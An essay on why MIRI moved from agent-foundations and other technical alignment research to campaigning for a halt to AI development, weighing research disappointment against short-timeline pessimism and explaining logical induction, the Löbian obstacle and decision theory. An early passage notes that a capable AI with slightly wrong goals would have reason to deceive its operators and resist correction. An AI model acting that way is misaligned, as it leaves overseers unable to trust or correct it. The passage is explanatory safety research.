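# Why MIRI Turned Away from Technical Alignment Research: Failed Agendas or Pessimism about Time

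## What did MIRI stop doing, and when?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it announced its present name in January 2013 (MIRI 2013). Its main work for most of the next decade was technical research on AI alignment, starting with mathematical theory in 2013, then a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017 to 2020. It now campaigns for an enforced international halt to the development of more capable AI. On its website, MIRI asks for a moratorium on superintelligence "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary".

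Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity want, even when the system is more capable than they are. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a very capable system with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to deceive its operators and resist correction. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) splits the problem into three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers repair their inevitable mistakes.

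### What agent foundations is

MIRI's researchers worked mostly on the first of those questions, which offered the most problems that someone could start on right away. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how an idealised agent should reason, decide, and trust itself or its successors. Its core is highly reliable agent design, the search for complete, principled descriptions of good reasoning and decision-making.

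Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain why theory should come first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to search the whole tree of possible moves and backtrack from the ends. Nobody can run that search on a full game, but a programmer who understands it can see what a practical chess program is approximating, and so why a given shortcut ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal solution for general intelligence before anyone built a system smarter than the people testing it.

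*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show what the existing theory lacks. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, his mind is large enough to hold the entire game, and he never has to think about himself. Theorists understand agents like Alexei well. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far. It gives an environment produced by a program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so that simpler ones count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is clear how the agent chooses its actions.

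Emmy, the example agent in "Embedded Agency", is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold even one complete hypothesis about it. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so she can alter herself, perhaps for the worse. When she reasons about the world, she must also reason about her own choice, which is part of it.

That last point may sound like a quibble. Demski and Garrabrant show that it isn't, with an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and receives whatever it takes. The agent has access to its own source code. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the 5 I get $x$, and if I take the 10 I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is larger than $y$ it takes the 5; otherwise it takes the 10. Now let $P$ be the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I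 get 0". Suppose $P$ has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5, and this makes $P$ true: the first half is correct, and the second half holds because the agent does not take the 10, and in logic a false condition implies anything. So a proof of $P$ would guarantee the truth of $P$, and the agent's logic is strong enough to prove that guarantee. Here Löb's theorem, from 1955, applies. With $\Box X$ for "$X$ is provable", it reads

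$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

If a system can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then it can prove $P$. The agent therefore finds its proof if it has enough time to search, and takes the five dollars, so thinking for longer does not help.

MIRI's researchers studied such puzzles for the sake of what Soares (2018) called "deconfusion", which means reaching the point where people can think about a topic like optimisation without accidentally talking nonsense. They did not expect the solutions to yield a design for a safe AI. Progress in deconfusion is hard for an outsider to measure.

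### From mathematics to the 2017 programme

In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) recounts that its founders first wanted to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was wrong, and alignment became the focus around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012, the staff put most of their effort into building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning.

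The later retreat consisted of several decisions, and they did not all concern the same research:

| Date | Decision | Research affected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Put mathematics first and do less public outreach | Agent foundations becomes the main focus |
| 2017 | Give priority to new, mostly unpublished work | The 2017 programme begins; agent foundations continues |
| December 2020 | Stop making the new work the main effort | The 2017 programme |
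| 2023, announced January 2024 | Put policy and communications first | All technical alignment research |
| End of June 2024 | Part with the Agent Foundations team | Agent foundations |

The 2013 decision was nearly the reverse of the one MIRI made ten years later. MIRI (2013) doubted that more public outreach would add much, and noted that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge could do it with a prestige that MIRI lacked. Mathematical research was also practical, because a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about the future, and a small workshop cost only about $5,000. A formal agenda followed in December 2014, with six supporting papers on topics such as decision theory and value learning. MIRI introduced the label "agent foundations" in a July 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), to distinguish this agenda from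 a second one that it was about to pursue in parallel.

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) announced new "very preliminary and exploratory" research that would stay private at least until late that year. Soares also forecast how much public progress the older agenda would make, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). He predicted a 3 for decision theory, the same as MIRI's score for 2016. He predicted a 2, down from 5, for logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (roughly, how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and how an agent should learn about a world it is part of). The forecasts partly reflected how many hours researchers would spend on each area, so agent foundations was getting less attention, at least in public. But the work had not stopped, and later that year MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting new directions while "continuing to push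 on our agent foundations agenda".

The 2017 programme looked for new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent and alignable from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters in many small steps. As Soares described it, the work involved building software to test the team's intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell. It could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas the older research had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI kept the results undisclosed by default. It also spent much more in this phase than before. Its budget was $1.75 million in 2016, and its spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its staff was largest, according to a fundraising appeal (MIRI 2025).

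### What "largely failed" referred to

In December 2020 Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, wrote that a project had "largely failed". Some readers mistakenly thought he meant agent foundations. One of them posted a forum question, *What Are Some Alternative Approaches to Understanding Agency/Intelligence?*, on the premise that MIRI had given up on its mainline approach to agent foundations. The questioner later changed the wording to "understanding agency" and linked to a comment by MIRI's Rob Bensinger about the ongoing agent-foundations work.

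The statement supports Bensinger's account. The project that Soares wrote off in MIRI (2020) was the "non-public-facing research" into foundations that would not depend on gradient descent. The same update lists that year's public work, much of which is plainly agent foundations. Scott Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing agency in which the line between agent and environment depends on how one divides up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world, which is the problem Emmy faces. Demski and Garrabrant had expanded *Embedded Agency*.

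Still, the forum questioner was partly right. The edited question distinguishes a narrow sense of "agent foundations", the problems in MIRI's published agenda, from a broad one, any research into how agency fundamentally works. The 2017 programme arguably fits the broad sense. Soares had called it "quite contiguous" with the older work, and had warned potential recruits that if MIRI's earlier theory didn't excite them, this probably wouldn't either. The 2017 programme's failure may therefore be some evidence against assumptions that both programmes shared, but it is poor evidence about whether the published mathematics was any good.

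In the comments on the 2025 appeal, a MIRI employee offering a personal opinion rated the two very differently, calling the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and saying that a large, speculative research push had produced essentially nothing. The employee dated that push to 2020 and 2021, which doesn't quite fit the official chronology, but it is hard to see what else the remark could refer to.

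### Policy first, and the end of the team

For the next two years MIRI had no main programme. Its leaders looked for better plans and wrote up their views, while both bodies of research continued with less support. The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

In 2023 MIRI adopted three objectives (policy, communications and research) and expected policy and communications to take priority over research. It made these priorities public in January 2024. Lisa Thiergart founded a Technical Governance Team in February 2024, and at least one researcher, Peter Barnett, moved there from technical alignment, according to MIRI's staff page. By May, MIRI (2024) described its objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

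The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI called this "parting ways" in its newsletter. Abram Demski, who lost his job, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

In late 2025 MIRI still supported "a small amount" of in-house alignment research, but most of its new research is now about governance. By mid-2026 its Technical Governance Team had six new papers to present at a machine-learning conference workshop, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). The older line of theory has moved to an organisation called Resolution, where Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat are members of a new group. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the group will continue "in the spirit of" the MIRI team.

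### Two explanations

The failed-agenda explanation is that MIRI's research produced too little or was aimed at the wrong thing. The pessimism explanation is that its leaders came to think alignment was too hard, or the time too short, for such research to matter. The same explanation may not fit every decision, because the decisions concerned different things. In 2020 MIRI's leaders were judging a mostly secret engineering project. In 2023 they ranked research of every kind against policy and communications. In 2024 they parted with a team whose mathematics was public.

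The question matters in practice to people who fund or do this kind of theory. After the team left, a network applied for grants on behalf of several former members of the team and received relatively little, according to a comment on the newsletter that MIRI (2024) posted to the forum LessWrong. A funder considering the group at Resolution has to decide how much MIRI's exit should count against it. If the mathematics failed after a decade of work by the people who believed in it most, that is a reason for caution whatever the funder expects from AI. If MIRI's leaders left because they expected superintelligence to arrive first, their exit is a reason for caution only as far as their forecast is sound. A funder who expects several more decades, or a halt that would provide them, could share MIRI's view of the danger and still pay for the theory.

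## How could the two explanations be told apart?

To judge how much MIRI's exit should count against the theory, a funder has to distinguish what MIRI's leaders said, what motivated them, and whether they were right. People who discuss the retreat often confuse these. MIRI cited rapid AI progress, but that doesn't prove that rapid progress was its motive. Even if it was, there could still have been something wrong with the mathematics.

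Even a full account of why MIRI's leaders left their research programme wouldn't show whether they were right to leave. If a drug company stops a trial because it has run out of money, nobody learns whether the drug works. MIRI's leaders could likewise have left a failing programme because of their forecasts about AI, or a promising one because they misjudged it. Their public statements are good evidence of the reasons they were willing to give, but to understand their motives one also has to look at when they made the decisions and what they did next. Whether they were right depends on the mathematics and on the future of AI.

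A project can also fail and still have been worth starting. The MIRI employee who wrote that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing also called it "absolutely the right bet" in the comments on MIRI's 2025 appeal. That claim is about the odds of success before the work began, and discussing it requires some way to write those odds down.

### A model of what the research was worth

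A simple model multiplies three probabilities by the stakes:

$$V = P(\text{matures in time}) \times P(\text{applies}) \times P(\text{changes the outcome}) \times S.$$

Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. A theory matures in time if it becomes usable before AI matches or exceeds humans in all areas. It applies if people can use it on the kind of AI that developers actually build. It changes the outcome if developers act on it and the outcome would otherwise have been bad. $S$ is how much better the good outcome is than the bad one.

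*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a model of this sort. Cotton-Barratt took the value of a little extra safety work to be the probability of facing a given problem times the probability that the extra work solves it. He didn't put a number on the stakes because he was only comparing ways of reducing existential risk, and the stakes cancel when they are the same for each option. They also cancel in MIRI's choice between theory and policy, as long as both aim to prevent the same catastrophe.

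What counts as "mature" depends on what the theory is for, and its defenders have given different answers. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found four:

- Incidental utility: the research sheds some light on safety topics, whether or not it deserves priority.
- Deconfusion: people who are less confused about agency will be better at finding and fixing safety problems, even if no final theory ever appears.
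- Precise specification: the research will yield a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up.
- Prediction: the research will yield a theory exact enough to take any AI system, including an opaque product of machine learning, and work out roughly what it will do.

Prediction requires much more than precise specification does. Precise specification needs only one system that people can understand and predict well enough to trust, while prediction needs this to be true of every system anyone builds.

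So a more ambitious theory does better on the second factor and worse on the first. A theory of all agents would apply to any AI developers built, but it is much harder to find than a theory of one specially built agent, which is useless if developers build something else. Deconfusion requires less mathematics than either, but people must then apply the insight to real systems by informal argument. Relying on that argument adds an assumption, and Rice and Manheim note that a plan is weaker the more assumptions it needs.

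### Slow research and short deadlines

Suppose that an unfinished theory has the same chance $h$ of maturing in every year. The probability that it matures within $T$ years is then

$$P(\text{matures in time}) = 1-(1-h)^T.$$

MIRI's January 2024 strategy update gives figures for $T$. It reports a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, in which the median forecast for human-level AI was nine years away and the mean was 14.6. The majority said under ten years, but one researcher's answer of 52 pulled the mean up. MIRI gave "30+ years" as an example of what no longer seemed likely. There is no comparable source for $h$, so the values of 5% and 1% below are only illustrations.

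| Yearly chance of maturing | 9 years | 14.6 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 53% | 79% |
| 1% | 9% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.6% (famous conjectures) | 5% | 8% | 16% |

The bottom row comes from data on real mathematics. AI Impacts, a research group, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and resolved them, with an update in 2020. The share still open falls roughly exponentially, as it would if each open conjecture had the same chance of being resolved every year. The half-life is 117 years, which implies a chance of about 0.6% a year.

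This comparison is loose. AI Impacts warned that various biases probably distort its figures. A partial theory of agency might also still be useful, whereas a conjecture is a single question with a definite answer. The yearly chance also need not stay constant, now that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done", as the mathematician Noga Alon told Quanta Magazine (2026).

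Pessimism about time moves a programme left along its row, while disappointment with results moves it down the column. Either change could fairly be described as the research being "too slow", and the final probability does not show which one occurred. The chance that a programme fails to mature in time is $(1-h)^T = e^{-\lambda T}$, with $\lambda = -\ln(1-h)$, so it depends only on the product of speed ($\lambda$) and time ($T$). For example, a programme with a 5% yearly chance and six years left has about a 26% chance of maturing, as does one with a 1% yearly chance and 30 years left.

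MIRI's own explanations compare the speed of its research with a deadline. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the team behind the 2017 programme was "moving too slowly, given our sense of how far off AGI may be" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly the human-level AI of the poll). When MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with the Agent Foundations team, it cited growing pessimism about significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Neither remark shows how much of the change was in the speed rather than the deadline.

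The lack of a finished theory after a decade of work is weak evidence for deciding between the two explanations. Someone in 2013 might have thought the yearly chance of producing a mature theory was equally likely to be 5% or 1%. The probability of ten years without one is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ in the first case and $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ in the second. By Bayes' rule, this person should lower the probability of the 5% figure from 50% to $0.60/(0.60+0.90)$, or 40%. It can be much more informative to look at which of the agenda's early problems researchers solved and whether the solutions helped with the harder ones.

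The two explanations have different implications if the deadline changes. If a halt turns nine years into 30, the 5% programme's chance of success rises from 37% to 79%, a gain of 42 percentage points, and the 1% programme's rises from 9% to 26%, a gain of 17. The slower programme gains more proportionally, since its chance triples while the other's roughly doubles. But value in the model depends on the percentage points gained, and at 26% the slower programme would still probably fail.

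The length of the halt matters a great deal. A programme with a 5% chance of maturing each year reaches even odds after about 14 years, while one with a 1% chance needs 69. The moratorium that MIRI asks for has no fixed end. If it lasted a century, the slower programme would have a 63% chance of maturing and the faster one more than 99%.

### What each explanation can mean

So far "pessimism" has meant short timelines, the belief that few years remain before AI matches or exceeds humans in every area. But MIRI's leaders could be pessimistic in other ways, and "failed agenda" is just as broad. The table lists the main versions of each and how a halt would affect them.

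| Belief | What it lowers in the model | Effect of a 30-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| *Pessimism:* little time is left | The number of years | Removes the problem |
| *Pessimism:* alignment is too hard for unaided humans | The yearly chance, for every human team | Small, unless people become more capable meanwhile |
| *Pessimism:* developers would not use the answer | The chance that the theory changes the outcome | Depends on what binds developers afterwards |
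| *Disappointment:* the research produced few results | The yearly chance, for this agenda | Modest |
| *Disappointment:* the research is irrelevant to deep learning | The chance that the theory applies | None, unless developers change methods |
| *Disappointment:* the team executed it badly | The yearly chance, for this team | Large, if others do better |

The belief about developers is easy to overlook because it concerns neither the mathematics nor the date. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from 2021, Yudkowsky raised the prospect of somebody else building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". He saw "no obvious winnable position". If he was right, one careful group with a correct theory would gain only a short delay, since the next group would not have to use it. Someone with this worry might not want to fund the mathematics even if they thought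 it was excellent and on schedule.

The theory's irrelevance to deep learning is hard to classify. Deep learning trains large neural networks by gradient descent, and the people who do it understand little of how the resulting systems reason. A theory for building agents from the ground up was never going to describe such systems. Its defenders were betting that developers could be persuaded, or would be forced, to build something else. If that bet failed because neural networks improved so quickly, one can say that the agenda failed, since its theorems are still correct but no longer apply to what people build, or that the forecast became more pessimistic.

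The explanations "too hard for unaided humans" and "few results" also overlap. Both lower the estimated yearly chance of success, the first for everyone and the second for MIRI. Soares said he was uncertain whether the 2017 programme had failed because of the team's implementation, the inherent difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the underlying theory. Bad execution would leave other groups with good reason to try, but someone who settled on inherent difficulty would have gone from disappointment with one project to pessimism about the whole field.

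Probably the most important complication is that the two explanations need not compete, since a failed project is evidence that the problem is hard. In its January 2024 update, MIRI gave humanity's poor understanding of alignment as the primary reason for thinking the situation dire, and added that little progress had been made relative to the need, "including at MIRI". Its leaders may have given up technical research because they were pessimistic, and become pessimistic partly because their own research disappointed them. Telling the explanations apart would then mean asking how much of the pessimism would have remained if the research had gone well.

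### Why pessimism alone does not pick a plan

Even deep pessimism is not in itself a reason to change plans. Suppose that theory has a 4% chance of preventing catastrophe, work on mainstream systems 2% and policy 1%. If bad news divides all three by ten, theory falls to 0.4%, but that is still twice the chance of the next option. A person who can work on only one of them should still choose theory.

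MIRI's leaders ranked plans by their chances of success. MIRI wrote in January 2024 that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. Pessimism about every plan therefore can't explain why policy overtook research. In their view, either research's chances fell by more than policy's, or policy's chances rose.

The second possibility fits neither explanation, because an organisation can leave a research programme whose prospects haven't changed when something else starts to look better. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky mentioned having written fiction about a world so well coordinated that it shut down all progress in computing, and said that Earth "was never going to go down that route". By the end of 2023, MIRI had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it had expected.

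Short timelines, unlike general pessimism, affect some plans more than others. In the illustration above, cutting 30 years to nine removes about half of the 5% programme's chance and two-thirds of the 1% programme's, so the slowest research loses the largest share. The Global Priorities Project, with which Cotton-Barratt was also affiliated, concluded in a project abstract that direct safety work is preferable if human-level AI comes soon, while theoretical work and capability building matter more if it comes later.

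But this is a reason to switch from theory to direct technical work, not yet a reason to give up technical work. Cotton-Barratt's model shows why it might even be a reason to do more. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. An extra unit of work therefore raises that chance by an amount proportional to $1/x$, where $x$ is the total work that will be done before the deadline. If the deadline is close, $x$ is small, so each extra unit raises the chance more.

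He compared a "soon" scenario, with human-level AI within 20 years, to a "later" one, 20 to 70 years away, using estimates from researchers at his institute. Their median estimates made the soon scenario only 0.22 times as likely as the later one. But work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the soon scenario, and the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives about 3.3, so he estimated that extra work aimed at the soon scenario would be roughly three times as valuable.

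The result reversed when Cotton-Barratt assumed, in a second version of the model, that work done today attracts more work in future. Work on the later problem then came out about 50% more valuable. He was hesitant to take either output at face value. Still, believing that AI is coming soon isn't a reason to stop technical research without some further belief, for instance that the direct methods don't work either.

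MIRI's leaders did hold that belief, but on its own it is a reason to work on theory. Suppose mainstream alignment methods have an 80% chance of working without help from theory. A mature theory can then change the outcome in at most 20% of cases, because the rest go well anyway. If the chance is only 5%, theory can change the outcome in up to 95% of cases, which makes it almost five times as valuable. Rice and Manheim found the same reasoning in the arguments for highly reliable agent design. All of them except incidental utility include the claim that smarter-than-human AI is impossible to align without it.

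In December 2020, MIRI's research leadership described itself as *remaining* quite pessimistic about most other alignment proposals. The leaders held this opinion both before and after they decided to change course, so it can't be what changed their minds.

### What evidence would discriminate

The most direct evidence would be how valuable MIRI's leaders think agent foundations research would be during a halt to AI development. Someone who is pessimistic only about time should want to fund it then, or even now so that the results are ready, while someone who thinks the agenda was misdirected should be indifferent. MIRI wrote in its January 2024 update that it had grown more doubtful that technical alignment research could succeed soon enough unless policy first gave the field more time. That condition suggests that time is the problem. But the statement covers all alignment research, so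 it doesn't show what MIRI expected of agent foundations in particular, and a favorable statement is weaker evidence than funding. Indifference could also mislead, because someone who believes that unaided humans should not attempt alignment at all could strongly want a halt and still see little use for this research during it.

The timing of each decision also helps. Decisions caused by disappointment should follow reviews of the research, while those caused by short timelines should follow news about what AI can do. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported "less concrete progress than we expected" on the 2017 programme and said MIRI was scaling it back as a result. The change of priorities came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. MIRI (2024) treats the two as separate steps in its end-of-year update, dating the start of the cutback in alignment research to late 2020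 and 2021. This suggests that disappointment led to the first step and short timelines to the second, but the evidence is not clear-cut. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a striking advance in language models, about half a year before the December 2020 announcement. An impressive neural network also shortens timelines and makes a theory of some other kind of AI less likely to apply, so a decision that follows such news could reflect pessimism about either time or the research.

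The researchers' own choices are also evidence. They know the work better than their managers do, so they should be among the first to notice if the agenda has stalled. Leaving the field favours the failed-agenda explanation, while continuing the work elsewhere for less money and security counts against it. But persistence is weaker evidence than it might seem, because people who spend years on an unusual kind of mathematics mostly believed in it to begin with, and their skills may not transfer well. It would be stronger evidence if a researcher turned down a good offer in another field, or if mathematicians with no history at MIRI took up the same problems. After the 2020 decision, some of the 2017 programme's staff left MIRI, some moved to other experiments and some tried to rescue the research, so this test is inconclusive for that programme.

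Finally, it matters whether the leaders dropped one agenda or all of them. Disappointment with one line of research should send them to another. In December 2020 MIRI was looking for "new angles of attack" on alignment, and the possibilities it listed included housing a more diverse set of research approaches and committing to an entirely new one. In 2023 it ranked technical research as a whole below policy and communications, as one would expect if its leaders doubted that any such research could succeed in time. But they might also have ranked it there because they had tried two agendas of their own, found nothing better in three years of searching, and concluded that they had run out of ideas. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether a promising new proposal would have brought them back. MIRI did keep a small amount of in-house alignment research going.

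## How far did MIRI's agent-foundations research get?

In MIRI's technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know two things before trusting a smarter-than-human system: precisely what problem it was supposed to solve, and why anyone should expect a practical design to solve it. The second question had to wait for practical designs, so the agenda addressed the first. Success would therefore look like Shannon's account of chess, which is precise even though nobody can run it. They thought near-term progress was possible but were less sure that anyone could solve the problems completely.

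MIRI's research agenda listed four topics under highly reliable agent design: reasoning about unproved mathematics, trusting a smarter successor, making decisions, and modelling a world that contains the agent. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant recast these as parts of a single problem and added subsystem alignment, which they presented as an open problem. The worry is that a search through a rich enough space of possibilities may find an optimiser with aims of its own.

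### Logical uncertainty

A person can know exactly how a machine works and still not know what it will do, because working that out takes time. Ordinary probability theory rules out this kind of ignorance, because it requires that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. That fact follows logically from any statement, including $1+1=2$, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of $1+1=2$, without doing any calculation.

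MIRI's researchers wanted to know how a reasoner with limited time could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical sentences, and in particular what starting distribution it could approximate. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive candidate in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer could approximate it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a market to assign probabilities to logical sentences. For every sentence $\phi$ there is a share that pays one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for $\phi$ on day $n$ is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A theorem prover slowly produces proofs in the background. Each trader is a program that looks for prices that don't make sense, and it must compute its trades for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$, the usual mathematical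 criterion for efficient computation.

A trader's shares have no settled value until somebody proves or refutes the sentences. The definition therefore considers their value in every "world" $\mathbb{W}$, meaning every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with what the prover has produced so far. Write $T_i$ for the trades made on day $i$ and $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ for the worlds still possible on day $n$. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

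$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\in\mathcal{PC}(D_n) \Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks only a fixed sum and its possible winnings grow forever. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

This condition implies many other properties, usually because a trader could get rich if they failed to hold. If the price of a sentence swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, so every price in a market that meets the criterion must converge. If the prices of a sentence and its negation added up to 80 cents, a trader could buy both and collect a dollar without knowing what the sentence means. Similar arguments show that prices come to reflect patterns well before the prover confirms them. If an efficient program can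 generate a list of theorems, their prices approach one dollar, often long before their proofs arrive. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in the late digits of $\pi$, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

The criterion also handles self-reference, which had caused problems for earlier theories. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would balance the market for the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues required each trader's orders to vary continuously with the price, which guarantees that a balancing price exists.

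They also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. One part lists all efficient traders, caps their losses, and merges them into one trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list. For each day $n$, the other part searches for prices at which the merged trader's orders would gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Those gains add up to at most one dollar over all days, so the merged trader cannot exploit the market. Neither can any trader inside it, because if one could, the merged trader would too.

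The algorithm searches for prices by brute force, trying one list of prices after another and checking each against every combination of truth values for the sentences traded. With 300 sentences there are already more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Garrabrant and colleagues called the runtime "abysmal". They also proved that, even with a better algorithm, no computable formula could give the time it takes for the price of a theorem to get within, say, a cent of one dollar. Such a formula could be used to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can do that.

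Still, this is close to the agenda's goal. A computer can approximate the limiting prices, which form a consistent probability distribution and give nonzero probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), a paper on prediction markets, describes the result as the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty.

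Garrabrant and colleagues called it a partial solution, however. Nobody can direct a logical inductor to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It is also not guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, a gap that turned out to matter for decision theory. In 1993 a mathematician could say what the failure of Fermat's last theorem would imply about elliptic curves. Once the theorem had a proof, its failure implied everything, including $1=2$. The earlier answer is more useful, but nobody has proved that a logical inductor will give it.

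### Trust in successors

An AI that builds a smarter successor has to judge it without working out everything it will do, because an AI that could work that out would be at least as smart as the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, in a 2013 draft about "tiling" agents. An agent tiles if it builds successors that share its important properties, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor.

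Consider an agent that takes an action only after proving, in some formal theory $T$, that the action is safe. It would like to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. Here is where it gets stuck:

1. The agent cannot list the successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general proof that anything the successor does will be safe.
2. It can read the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor takes an action $b$ only if $T$ proves the sentence $S_b$, "$b$ is safe".
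3. To conclude that $b$ really is safe, it needs one more step, $\Box S_b \to S_b$: if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ proves $\Box S_b \to S_b$, then $T$ proves $S_b$.
5. The agent needs step 3 for every action the successor might consider. A theory that supplied it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

So a sound theory cannot prove its own soundness, but it can prove the soundness of a weaker one. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses $T_5$ can approve a successor that uses $T_4$, which can approve one that uses $T_3$. After five generations the chain reaches $T_0$ and stops. Starting with a stronger theory only delays this, and each successor, though meant to be an improvement, has a weaker logic than its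 parent. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle. It also affects an agent that edits its own code, because such an agent cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two partial solutions. Both produce an endless sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's logic falls below a chosen strength. In one, parametric polymorphism, the agents reason about an unspecified number $\kappa$ in place of the definite level in the hierarchy above. They never learn anything about $\kappa$, so they never find out that they have reached the bottom. According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent can always build another like itself, but with some loss of proving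 power.

The other construction avoids that drawback but runs into what MIRI's researchers called the procrastination paradox. An agent must press a button at some point, on any day it likes. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's agent will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press it, and the button never gets pressed. According to Demski and Garrabrant, agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own proofs are inconsistent, while agents that trust their future selves without a reason tend to be consistent but unreliable. In 2019 the positive results still covered only limited agents such as satisficers, which accept any outcome above some threshold instead of looking for the best one.

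*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questioned early on whether this work matters if real AI systems don't run on proofs. It argued that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that a proof about the physical world is no more reliable than its assumptions about probability. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practical agents would not rely on formal logic. They used logic as a simple test case, and noted that many of the same obstacles had reappeared in early theories that combined logic with probability.

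Probability eventually helped with the Löbian obstacle. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. But a logical inductor only forms beliefs and doesn't choose actions, so the theorem is not yet a result about agents that build other agents. Other researchers have kept working within logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid the obstacle.

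### Decision theory

In its agenda, MIRI sought a procedure that, given an agent, its environment and its preferences, always identifies the best available action. Philosophers already had two main candidates. In causal decision theory, the best action is the one that will cause the best results. In evidential decision theory, it is the one you would be happiest to learn you had taken.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third decision theory. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome. This makes a difference when something else computes the same function, such as a copy of the agent or someone good at predicting it.

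Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard puzzle, is one such case. A man is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to town if he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he will pay. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1 million.

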